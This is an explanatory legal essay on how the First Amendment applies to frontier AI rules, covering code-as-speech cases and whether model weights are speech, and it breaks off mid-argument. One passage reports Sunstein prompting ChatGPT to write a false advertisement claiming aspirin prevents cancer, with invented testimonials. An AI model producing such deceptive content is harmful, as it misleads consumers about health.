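# First Amendment limits on frontier AI regulation

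## What frontier AI rules require and how courts review them under the First Amendment

The First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and the same limit applies to the states. In recent years Congress, state legislatures and the White House have proposed or adopted rules for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which lawmakers often identify by the computing power used to train them. A company can challenge such a rule in court by arguing that it limits speech, because people write and publish the software and other people read what the models produce. The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on that argument, so lawyers rely on old cases about flags and draft cards and recent ones about a video app and a counsellor.

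### The parts of a model

A rule on "AI" may cover only one part of the system, and the parts differ in ways that matter to a judge. Training data is the text, images, code and other material from which a model learns. Training code is the program that engineers write, usually in Python, to feed that data to the model and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the data well. Those numbers, called the model weights, determine how the model turns an input into an output, and engineers do not set them one by one. Inference code is the program that applies the weights when somebody uses the model, and the output is the text, image, code or command that results.

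In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, the lawyer Michel Paradis (2024) describes how a large language model answers a user's question. Algorithms turn the question into numbers called embeddings. A second set of algorithms combines the embeddings with successive layers of weights, through many rounds of simple arithmetic, to produce a set of probable outputs. A final algorithm turns these into readable text. Engineers can make the result more or less predictable by changing a setting called the temperature, usually without changing the weights. Paradis argues that code and weights call for different constitutional tests because code does something, while weights only hold information.

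A developer also chooses how to make a model available. It can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through an interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download and run. "Release" can mean either, and a ban on one may still allow the other.

### What the rules require

Pre-release approval rules require a developer to get a licence, or certify that a model is safe, before training, deploying or publishing it. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, who work at two AI safety organisations, base their version on the certification of aircraft designs, the staged testing of new drugs, and the separate permits a company needs to build a nuclear reactor and to run it. Their version would give the government control over training, the publication of weights and access through an interface.

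Limits on publication stop people from making weights or research public. A statute might forbid anyone to post the weights of a very capable model for download. Mark and Scher also consider classifying AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does with sensitive nuclear research, so that publishing it would carry penalties like those for publishing other secrets.

Compelled disclosure is a legal duty to publish or report information. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a description of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reports that the trial judge let it stand for now but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

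Actual bills combine these kinds of rules. Paradis points to California's SB 1047, which would have regulated both the development and the dissemination of models that were expensive to train or could have "hazardous capabilities". The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

### Does the First Amendment apply at all?

Coverage means that the First Amendment applies to an activity, and protection means that it shields a covered activity from the particular law at issue. For example, a protester's act may be covered, but the state may still convict him for it. If an activity is not covered, the judge applies rational-basis review and will uphold the law for nearly any sensible reason.

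The First Amendment clearly covers speaking, writing and publishing. Acts are harder to classify, since almost any act can carry a message for the person who does it. The leading example is the Supreme Court's *Spence v. Washington* (1974). In May 1970 a college student in Seattle hung an American flag upside down from his apartment window, with a peace symbol in black tape on it, to protest against the invasion of Cambodia and the killings at Kent State University a few days earlier. Washington State convicted him of improper use of the flag. The justices reversed the conviction because he intended to convey "a particularized message" and people who saw the flag were very likely to understand it. Lawyers now call this the Spence test for expressive conduct. Its result depends heavily on the setting, and the justices remarked that by 1974 a student's upside-down flag might have looked like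 "nothing more than bizarre behavior".

A song does not have to pass the Spence test to receive First Amendment protection. Paradis points out that the Supreme Court protects music as strictly as lyrics, although music has no literal meaning. Much therefore depends on whether a judge compares publishing weights to publishing a text in an unreadable format or to handing over a working machine. Courts faced an early form of this choice in the 1990s, when programmers wanted to publish encryption software.

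A rule can raise a First Amendment question without regulating expression directly. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the company and some of its users challenged an act of Congress that would in effect ban the app unless its Chinese parent gave up control. The Supreme Court doubted that a rule on corporate control regulates expression, but recognised that some laws regulating non-expressive activity place a "disproportionate burden" on people exercising First Amendment rights. It acknowledged that it had never set out a clear framework for identifying such laws, and did not supply one. It assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the act. A judge reviewing a frontier AI rule could do the same, leaving open whether the First Amendment covers such rules.

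Trial judges have also hesitated to treat AI outputs as speech. One of the first to face the issue was hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. She was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that a language model's output is speech, and the parties settled before the court gave a firmer answer, according to Daniel Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026). *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), by TechFreedom, a think tank that argues for wide speech rights online, begins with the ruling and calls it a conclusion reached "in the teeth of law and logic".

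Even if machines have no rights, restrictions on AI can still raise First Amendment issues, according to the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024). He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that a restriction may raise serious issues if it applies to or affects human speakers and writers, or human viewers, listeners and readers. Most frontier AI rules affect people in at least one of these groups, so the cases depend on the details of each rule.

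### How closely a court looks

Once a judge has found or assumed that the First Amendment covers the regulated activity, the outcome depends heavily on the level of review, which in turn depends on whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court restated two ways a law can be content-based. Its text may single out speech for its topic or message, or in some cases for its function or purpose. A law whose text looks neutral is also content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what people are saying, or adopted it because it disliked the message. A content-neutral law applies whatever the speaker says, as a city's limit on concert volume does.

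Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The law must also use the least restrictive means, and laws rarely survive this test (Lyons 2026, *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*). Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which a law survives if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

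The version of intermediate scrutiny for acts that mix speech with something else comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft registration card on the steps of a Boston courthouse in 1966, in front of a crowd, to win people over to his antiwar beliefs. Congress had made it a crime the year before to destroy such a card knowingly. The justices refused to accept that an "apparently limitless variety of conduct" becomes speech whenever someone means to express an idea by it. They then assumed that O'Brien's act had enough of a message to count, and upheld his conviction because the law met four conditions:

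1. The government has the constitutional power to make the rule.
2. The rule furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
4. The incidental limit on expression is no greater than the interest requires.

The government needed draft cards for administrative reasons, such as proving that a man had registered and reminding him to report a change of address. Burning a card harmed the draft system equally whatever the burner thought of the war.

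Later courts have relaxed the fourth condition. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court said a rule need not be the least restrictive one available, as long as the government would serve its interest less effectively without the rule and the rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court also gave weight to Congress's predictions. When TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data, the Court answered that lawmakers may act on reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, especially in national security, where information is hard to get.

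The third condition determines whether the O'Brien test applies. In *Spence* the Supreme Court declined to use the test because the only interest that could have supported the conviction was in preserving the flag as a symbol, which concerns expression. A government that wants this milder test for an AI rule therefore has to show that it is concerned about something other than what a model tells people.

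A state cannot turn a restriction on speech into a regulation of conduct by relabeling the speech. Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and the lower courts treated the ban as a rule on professional conduct that burdened speech only incidentally. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of nine Supreme Court justices disagreed as to a counsellor who only talked with her clients, because calling the talk a "treatment" did not make it conduct. They said a burden on speech can be incidental if the speech is closely tied to separately unlawful conduct, or if the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content. They also found that the Colorado law permitted one viewpoint and forbade another, which is the form of content regulation that courts tolerate least. Drafting an AI statute in the language of product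 safety may therefore not shield it from First Amendment scrutiny. A judge will look at what the statute does in the case at hand, even if most of its applications concern ordinary conduct.

A few narrow, long-established categories of speech, including fraud and defamation, fall outside these rules. Sunstein thinks such speech is also unprotected when an AI produces it. In April 2023 he asked ChatGPT to write a false advertisement claiming that aspirin prevents cancer, and it did, with invented testimonials. He thinks Congress might well be able to require developers to keep such material from spreading, but that a statute simply barring AI systems from producing unprotected speech could be too vague to enforce.

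Lyons roughly sorts the remaining rules by the level of scrutiny he expects courts to apply. He expects them to apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict chatbot messages about self-harm or require chatbots to be viewpoint-neutral, and to strike those laws down. He expects intermediate scrutiny for privacy rules and transparency mandates, which he thinks have a real chance of surviving. His prediction about transparency mandates is the least certain, because courts have separate tests for commercial disclosures, and a Lawfare analysis finds that the most lenient of those tests has become harder for governments to rely on since 2018.

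### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order or permit rule that stops speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. The threat of prison also deters speech, but a person who faces only a later penalty can still publish and then defend the publication in court. An effective prior restraint keeps the public from learning what was suppressed.

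Mark and Scher divide prior restraints into classic and administrative ones. A classic restraint prohibits a publication outright, and the government must show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety to justify it. An administrative restraint is a permit system, which can be lawful if it has the right procedural safeguards. Mark and Scher put the classification of AI research in the first category and approval before release in the second, and they expect courts to treat the second much more favorably. This analysis applies only to restraints on speech, so a licence requirement for operating a reactor raises no First Amendment issue, even though it also restrains the operator in advance.

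### One statute, several answers

Suppose Congress passes this law: "No person may release an AI model that can give substantial help in an attack intended to kill a large number of people." A developer sues because it wants to publish the weights of a finished model that, in testing, gives competent advice on growing a dangerous pathogen.

A judge might find that publishing the weights is conduct without a message. The developer could reply that open publication expresses a belief in open science, but people who download the file want to run it, and few would see it as a statement. That makes the claim weak under the Spence test, and O'Brien's refusal to treat a "limitless variety" of conduct as speech weakens it further. If publication isn't expressive, the government needs only a rational basis, which it clearly has. The developer would do better to bring in users, as TikTok did, and argue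 that the ban falls disproportionately on people who would use the model to write, study and do research.

A different judge might accept that the First Amendment applies but treat the statute as a content-neutral rule about a dangerous capability and apply the four O'Brien conditions. Congress can regulate a national market in software, and preventing mass killing is clearly an important interest. On the third condition, the government will argue that it wants to prevent deaths, not suppress ideas, much as it argued in the TikTok case that it feared the loss of data. On the last, the developer will object that the statute keeps the whole model from the public, including the parts that help with chemistry homework, when supervised access with filters would be enough. That objection would not necessarily defeat the statute under intermediate scrutiny, particularly if Congress has built a record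 of test results and expert testimony.

The statute's wording makes this middle route difficult. It applies to a model because of what the model can tell someone, and the harm comes about when a reader understands the advice and follows it. One reason the justices gave for calling the TikTok law neutral was that the company could not escape it by changing its speech. Here the developer can escape the ban that way, by filtering virology out of the training data or training the model to refuse. In the same passage, the justices cited the federal ban on material support for terrorists, at issue in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), as a law that regulates speech by its function or purpose. A ban based on "substantial help in an attack" sounds much like that kind of law. If a judge holds that releasing weights is speech, strict scrutiny therefore looks more likely, and the ruling on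 coverage matters more to the outcome than it first appears.

The statute could survive strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court upheld the material-support law in *Holder*, and the federal appeals court that heard the TikTok case assumed that strict scrutiny applied and found that the act satisfied it. Nobody will dispute that the government has a compelling interest in preventing attacks. The parties would argue over evidence of how much the model adds to what a library or an already public model offers, and whether a narrower rule would prevent nearly as many attacks. The government would probably lose if it could offer only general alarm on those questions. It also could not rely too heavily on the TikTok case, because the Supreme Court stressed that its holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own inquiry.

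Small changes to the statute's text would also change the First Amendment analysis. Adding "unless the Secretary of Commerce has first certified the model as safe" would turn the law into a permit system. If weights are speech, the developer could then challenge it as a prior restraint, and the government would have to defend its procedures as well as its purpose. A statute that punished anyone who uses a model to instruct a person known to be planning an attack would come much closer to regulating speech tied to a separate crime, which has little protection whoever the speaker is. The government could not make that argument for the original wording, which applies when a model is released, before any crime is under way or anyone has asked the model anything. A ban on models that can themselves break into computer systems would give the government a stronger claim to be regulating what a product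 does.

### The two groups of writers

The participants in the debate over these classifications fall into two loose groups. Free-speech scholars, including Lyons, Paradis and Eugene Volokh, a law professor who stresses the rights of listeners, start from First Amendment doctrine and generally favour wide coverage of AI. Two advocacy bodies take a similar approach: TechFreedom and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which objects to compelled disclosures and to government interference in how developers design their models. Safety-focused legal researchers ask which rules against severe AI risks would survive in court. This group includes Mark and Scher, LawAI and, for the purposes of this debate, the law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, who have jointly argued that model weights are almost never anyone's expression.

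Sunstein applies ordinary free speech principles to AI but leaves open whether people have a First Amendment right to hear from a machine when no human is speaking. Lyons thinks that well-designed regulation has a good chance of surviving First Amendment review. Salib wrote an article titled "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech". Mark and Scher have similar worries about catastrophe but think the First Amendment likely protects text that a person uses a model to create.

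The usual alignment nearly reverses on which parts of a model the First Amendment protects. Paradis, the free-speech advocate, would apply strict scrutiny to rules on a language model's weights and only the O'Brien test to rules on most algorithms. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the training and inference algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They would not extend that protection to the weights, which they compare to object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

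## When computer code counts as speech

Mark and Scher compare model weights to object code, drawing on a line of cases that began in the 1990s with encryption software. The Supreme Court has not settled when computer code is speech. Federal appeals courts have addressed the question, but each court's rulings bind only the lower courts in its own group of states, so programmers in Ohio and New Jersey may now be subject to different rules.

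### Encryption and DVDs

In the 1990s, federal export rules required a licence to send encryption software abroad, and officials treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a professor who had written an encryption algorithm, wanted to publish its source code without asking permission. He brought a facial challenge, which asks a judge to strike down a rule entirely, not just as it applies to the person suing. He won before the trial judge, and in May 1999 a divided three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit also ruled for him in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*.

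Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority, gave two reasons for treating source code as expression. Programmers write it in a form that people can read, while object code is meant for the machine. The evidence also showed that cryptographers communicated in source code, using it to state hypotheses precisely and let colleagues check their work. The majority took no position on object code because nobody had offered evidence that people use it to express anything. The majority treated the rules as a prior restraint because Bernstein had to get permission before he published.

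Judge Bright supplied the second vote somewhat reluctantly. He agreed that programmers communicate through source code but saw merit in the dissent, and suggested that the case might be suitable for Supreme Court review, according to the Internet Library, a collection of case summaries on internet law. Judge Nelson, dissenting, called encryption source code a building tool. He wrote that academics may share it to show what they have built, but that its ultimate purpose is to encrypt messages.

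In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 the court dismissed the case and sent it back to the trial judge, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein complained that the new rules were still too burdensome, and the litigation was still going in 2003. The 1999 opinion therefore binds no court, although judges still discuss its reasoning.

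Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, challenged the same rules. He wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work (Fromer 2001, *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech*). Export officials told him that he could freely export the printed first chapter of his textbook, which contained encryption code, but would need a licence to export an electronic version that included the controlled software. The trial judge sided with the government. He thought source code was not expressive enough to count as protected speech, and he found the rules content-neutral and suitably tailored, partly because academics could still discuss encryption in print.

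In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed the trial judge. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. Source code, it held, is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". Unlike the Ninth Circuit majority, it did not base this conclusion on evidence of how people in the field used the code. The court acknowledged that code also makes computers do things, but thought judges should consider this when deciding, under intermediate scrutiny, whether the government may regulate the code. It did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. The government had by then amended them, so the court sent the case back for the trial judge to examine the new version and decide whether Junger could bring a facial challenge at all.

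The third case is the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a magazine for computer hackers, posted the source and object code of a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. Film studios obtained an injunction against him under a federal copyright law that forbids trafficking in such tools. He argued that the code was speech.

The judges distinguished between code addressed to a computer, to a user and to another programmer. A year earlier, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, their court had dealt with software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. From that case they took the rule that instructions to a computer are never protected speech, even though they are a kind of communication. Code addressed to an ordinary user may be speech, depending on whether it engages the user's mind or will. Clicking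 to start a program does not make it more expressive. But when one programmer addresses another, the judges accepted that the First Amendment covers both source and object code, because a skilled reader can learn something from either.

Corley lost the case even though the judges agreed that the First Amendment covered his program. They applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the injunction because the law targeted the program's ability to instruct a computer to decrypt a DVD, which they did not regard as speech.

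### The printed-gun files

The next major appeals ruling came a quarter-century later, on February 12, 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) wrote it for a panel of the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware.

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer. Its best-known files are for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. It also offers files for AR-15 rifle parts and plain text files about gun assembly and firearms law. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told the company to stop publishing printable-gun files for use by the state's residents, and threatened to sue. The company took the files offline and for some months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

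That November New Jersey made it a crime to distribute certain digital instructions to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers design files and other code, stored as a digital model, that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or a gun part. Defense Distributed resumed online publication in 2020, but screened out New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation whose members wanted the files, argued that all computer code is speech and that the law censored it.

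The Third Circuit judges agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code. They refused to presume that it does, because code is inherently functional. A person who wants First Amendment scrutiny must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. Judge Krause listed what a court should look at:

1. The technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code.
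2. How the writer or the user interacts with it in practice.
3. Who is communicating through it, and with whom or what.
4. Whether it is there to perform a function, to express an idea, or both.
5. What, if anything, it communicates.

She rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code with music, reasoning that playing or composing music is always expressive, while some code only performs a task. She thought code was more like navigational charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as technical tools, closer to a compass than to a book. A rule that covered all code would also invite First Amendment challenges to laws against ransomware.

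The plaintiffs argued more broadly that code is information, and that the Supreme Court has called the creation and dissemination of information speech. The Court did so in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions. Judge Krause answered that the justices had not needed that phrase to decide the case. They struck down a Vermont law because it discriminated between viewpoints, and assumed for the sake of argument that the data was a mere commodity. The plaintiffs also cited *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the justices protected the disclosure of an illegally recorded phone call. Krause noted that the recording was of union leaders discussing a public issue, and that it was passed on so that people could hear what they said.

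The complaint failed for two reasons. First, the plaintiffs had not explained which of their files the statute prohibited. They listed formats and described some files only as "concerning" the Liberator or a rifle magazine, which could describe a history of the pistol that the law allows them to send. Second, even if the statute covered some files, the plaintiffs had said only in general terms that each one had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". They had not described what the files communicated or how people used them, and had declined the trial judge's invitation to add such details. The panel therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether files for printing guns are speech.

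The panel also rejected a claim that the law was too vague. The plaintiffs had argued that nobody can tell what "may be used" means, because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. The judges answered that the law names a narrow class of files and a specific function, and that a jury can decide whether a file performs it. Lawmakers who want to regulate AI models by their capabilities can cite that reasoning, although proving that a model will give substantial help in an attack is much harder than proving that a file will program a printer.

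The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing in March 2026, and the Third Circuit refused on April 10.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers then asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argue that the appeals courts now disagree about when a judge should consider what code does. In the Sixth Circuit, the judge first accepts that the code is speech, then weighs its function to decide how far the government may regulate it. In the Third Circuit, the code's function is a reason to demand more evidence before the First Amendment applies. The petition also reports that two weeks after the ruling, a federal trial judge in Florida found the Third Circuit's approach persuasive in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* and denied temporary relief because the plaintiff had not supplied enough facts.

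The courts disagree less than the petition suggests. Bernstein and Junger would probably pass Judge Krause's test, since both were professors who wanted to share readable source code with people who would study it. The courts differ when nobody has shown how people use the code. The petition asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", but the Third Circuit too would cover code that a plaintiff has shown to communicate ideas. The courts disagree about who has to show that the code communicates ideas, and how early in the case.

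Blackman and Flores also claim a wider consensus for their view. They cite the Second Circuit's statement in *Corley* that code conveying information is speech, and *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. said the other appeals courts agreed. *Green* adds little support, because First Amendment coverage was not in dispute there. *Corley* partly supports each side. The Second Circuit considered function late in the analysis for code that programmers share with each other, as in *Junger*, but excluded instructions to a computer from coverage at the outset, much as the Third Circuit does with purely functional code.

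Two features of the case may discourage the justices from using it to decide the status of code. The first reason the complaint failed was that the plaintiffs never said which files the law prohibits. That reason does not depend on any theory of coverage, so they could win their argument about *Junger* and still have a defective complaint. The petition also raises the question of where the case belongs. A Texas judge transferred it to New Jersey, and the appeals court for Texas later held the transfer unlawful, but the New Jersey court refused to send it back. The Supreme Court could take up only that dispute and leave the status of code undecided.

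The case is now a petition at the Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, and the justices were due to discuss the petition on October 9, but on September 24 the Court asked the state for a response. Edwards (2026) points out in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, published on a gun-rights news site, that a single justice can prompt such a request. The request therefore shows some interest but does not mean that the Court will hear the case. After an extension, New Jersey filed its brief opposing review on November 25, 2026. At the start of December, the Court had not decided whether to take the case.

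### Kerr's objection

The Third Circuit's reasoning draws heavily on the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticised *Junger* in a 2000 article, *Are We Overprotecting Code?* Kerr objects that everything expresses information about itself. Anyone can learn how padlocks work by taking one apart, perhaps better than from any diagram, but nobody thinks that a law on the sale of padlocks restricts speech. Judge Krause quotes two of his other examples, that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach someone how to do it, and that a kick in the shins communicates the concept of a kick in the shins very well. If the First Amendment covered code merely because a person can learn from it how it works, it would have to cover these acts too.

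Defenders of the *Junger* rule often reply that code's function doesn't affect whether the First Amendment covers it. Sobel, Rotenberg and colleagues (1999) argued in a brief supporting Junger that a text's functional qualities do not reduce its status as protected speech. Blackman and Flores argue that threats and incitement also have practical effects, yet judges still treat them as speech and ask when the government may punish them. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a threat works by frightening a person who understands it, while a program can work without anyone understanding it.

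A better reply to Kerr's objection is that programmers use source code to communicate. They write it with names and comments for human readers, publish it for criticism, and often find it the most exact way to state an idea. The majority in *Bernstein* relied on evidence of this kind. A padlock, by contrast, is not written in a language, and locksmiths don't send each other padlocks to argue about locks. Kerr's objection is a good answer to the claim that the capacity to inform is enough to make code speech, but it does not undermine a claim based on an established practice of communication.

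However, that reply supports less than the petitioners want. It justifies coverage for code that people read and discuss, which the Third Circuit's test allows. Blackman and Flores themselves write that the relevant line is communication to human beings, "not functional capacity as such". On their view, too, code that gives instructions only to machines has a weak claim to coverage.

The petitioners have a stronger case in the remaining dispute, which is over the burden of proof. Under the Third Circuit's rule, a plaintiff must set out technical facts about a possibly unfamiliar kind of file before the usual evidence-gathering has begun. If the complaint falls short, the government never has to justify its law. The Supreme Court has extended the First Amendment to films, the internet and video games without requiring proof that each work qualifies. New Jersey can answer that the Court has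 long required people who claim their conduct is expressive to show that the First Amendment applies, and that most software, such as the code in a washing machine, is nothing like a film. The Third Circuit did not require much in this case, since the plaintiffs could have described what the Liberator files contain and how people study them. A rule requiring proof of how most downloaders use a file would be much harder to satisfy.

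### Two misleading slogans

People who say that "code is speech" usually have *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley* in mind. None of these cases produced a lasting appeals ruling that struck down a restriction on code. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein*, the Sixth Circuit sent *Junger* back undecided, and the Second Circuit upheld the restriction in *Corley*. The slogan also blurs the difference between coverage and protection. Even where the First Amendment covers code, a law aimed at what the code does may only have to pass intermediate scrutiny, as the law in *Corley* did.

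The claim that code is not speech also misstates the 2026 ruling. Edwards reports that the Third Circuit held "pure code" to be unprotected, but the judges said this only of purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Everytown Law, which supports gun regulation and was on New Jersey's side in the case, headlined its analysis *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*. New Jersey did win, but the judges never decided whether its law would survive scrutiny if the files were speech. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) understates the ruling by attributing the dismissal largely to "legal technicalities". The plaintiffs lost on their complaint, but under a new rule about what the First Amendment covers, which trial judges in three states must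 now follow.

### An article, a program and a printer file

An algorithm in a journal article is the easiest case. Its author is writing for other researchers, who read it to understand and criticise a method. All of the courts discussed here would treat it as speech, even though a reader could type it into a computer. Even the export officials in *Junger* allowed the printed chapter to leave the country, but they restricted the electronic version. That distinction is hard to defend as one between speech and conduct, since the same professor was explaining the same code to the same readers. The better explanation is that an electronic copy is easier to run. On the Sixth Circuit's approach, this affects how far the government may regulate the copy, but the copy is still speech.

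Whether a compiled program counts as speech depends on who receives it. Suppose a company sells accounting software as object code to a buyer who wants correct totals and will never look at the instructions. *Bernstein* leaves open whether object code is speech, and *Junger* concerned source code. Under *Corley*, the code would count as speech between programmers, but not necessarily when it reaches an ordinary customer. In the Third Circuit, the company would have to show an expressive use, which would be difficult. A security researcher who sends a colleague object code so that they can study a flaw in it together has a much stronger claim under both *Corley* and the Third Circuit's test.

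What a program shows its user is a separate matter. A video game also reaches its players as object code, but the Supreme Court protected video games in 2011 because of what players see and hear. A state cannot avoid that ruling by claiming to regulate only the compiled file.

Sending a file straight to a 3D printer, which makes a part without anyone reading the instructions, is communication with a machine. *Corley* excludes such communication, and such a file is as close as any to what the Third Circuit means by purely functional code. The gun-file plaintiffs object that their files do not run by themselves, because a person must still supply software, materials and judgment. The *Corley* judges would not have given much weight to a person who merely presses a button, but the plaintiffs describe a larger human role. They say some of their files are for design and study and cannot go directly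 into a printer. If they had explained this file by file, the Third Circuit would have had a harder case.

The hardest case is a publicly posted file that some people will open to study the design and others will only print, so it is speech to some and machine instructions to others. The Third Circuit did not say how much study would be enough for the First Amendment to apply. In *Corley*, the judges faced a similar mixture and treated the posting as covered, but upheld the restriction because it was aimed at what the program did. New Jersey might well win that way too, but it would have to defend its law with evidence under intermediate scrutiny. Model weights pose the same problem, with the added difficulty that hardly anyone can read them.

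## Whether model weights count as speech

No appeals court has decided whether publishing a model's weights is speech. Lawyers began to argue about it in earnest in early 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for public comments on models whose weights anyone can download. President Biden had ordered a report on such models, and the NTIA had to write it.

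### The comments to the Commerce Department

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, and Mozilla led a letter with nearly fifty other organisations and scholars. They cited the code cases and warned that courts might apply the First Amendment to export controls on publishing weights. In a separate comment, CDT (2024) told the agency that it might have to tailor its policy on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

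Chilson and Whitehair (2024) argued that weights communicate information to a computer, as object code does, and that anyone who wants to publish them has a protected interest in doing so. They made this argument in *Public Interest Comment*, a submission from the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. They relied on the trial judge in *Bernstein*, who in 1996 compared object code to a player piano roll, which directs the instrument rather than a musician, though the music is still speech. The judge added that recipes, manuals and even technical information about building a hydrogen bomb are often purely functional, but are also speech.

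These precedents and analogies give weak support for treating model weights as speech. The Ninth Circuit majority in *Bernstein* did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, and *Corley* excludes instructions to a computer. Recipes and manuals differ from weights because they instruct people. The piano roll is a better comparison, but the First Amendment protects it because of the music, and the audience hears the piece that the composer wrote. It is much less clear what would correspond to the music in a set of weights.

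Chilson and Whitehair also pointed out that others besides the publisher have something at stake, including the sites that host models, the companies that rent out computers to run them, the developers who build apps on them and the people who use those apps. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of the report from the inquiry, notes the claim that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights and attributes it to "some commenters".

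### The case against coverage

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, answered the joint letter ten days after its date. Later that year he joined Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in writing Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a defence of California's SB 1047 against First Amendment objections. Taken together, the two articles rest on three premises:

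1. No person writes the weights, because a training run produces them.
2. No person can read them.
3. People use them mainly to make a machine do something.

Rozenshtein argues mainly from how people use code. He thinks code is speech only when people use it much as they use other means of communication, so that its expressive role outweighs its functional one. He admits that this is a spectrum with no clear dividing line, but places weights well toward the functional end because they serve as instructions for running the model. To illustrate, he prints a short Python program that creates a toy model beside the toy model's weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the program, but the weights are a block of decimals that he says even a skilled engineer could not interpret.

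Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that model weights fail the Spence test because nobody designs them to convey a particular message and nobody who looks at them would understand one. They reason that vast machine-learning operations create the weights, so people have almost no influence over, or understanding of, what the raw numbers might communicate. In his own law review article, Salib adds that nobody can specify or predict an AI system's outputs with much precision, because the system learns its code and the code is too complex to interpret.

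Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on distributing weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model. He compares this to banning the sale of a video game, which the government could not do even though, in his view, the First Amendment does not protect the game's object code as such. He thinks this exception will seldom matter because most people use models such as ChatGPT through the cloud and never need the weights. He also accepts that the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights to make a point, such as opposition to AI regulation, though the government could still win under the O'Brien test.

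The joint article allows somewhat more constitutional protection. It describes general AI systems as tools for expression, which get some protection, but less than speech itself. It expects that a court would strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. It would also object if California rejected developers' safety certificates unread, or deliberately set standards that no developer could meet. But it defends a rule like SB 1047's, which would have required a developer either to certify that it had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous capabilities or to take precautions against misuse. It concedes that the bill would have prevented some open releases, because a developer that has published its weights probably cannot take those precautions.

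### Paradis's case for strict scrutiny

Paradis replied in July 2024. He limits his claim to large language models and assumes that a model of Go moves or protein folding gets whatever protection scientific data gets. His argument runs in four steps:

1. The weights are data. The algorithms that use them are instructions, and courts have long allowed more regulation of instructions.
2. The data encode a body of text made up of "pure speech", a term the Supreme Court has used for words, images and symbols that communicate ideas.
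3. Choosing and weighting that text is editorial judgment, which the First Amendment protects.
4. The file's unreadability makes no difference, because nearly all electronic speech is unreadable until a machine decodes it.

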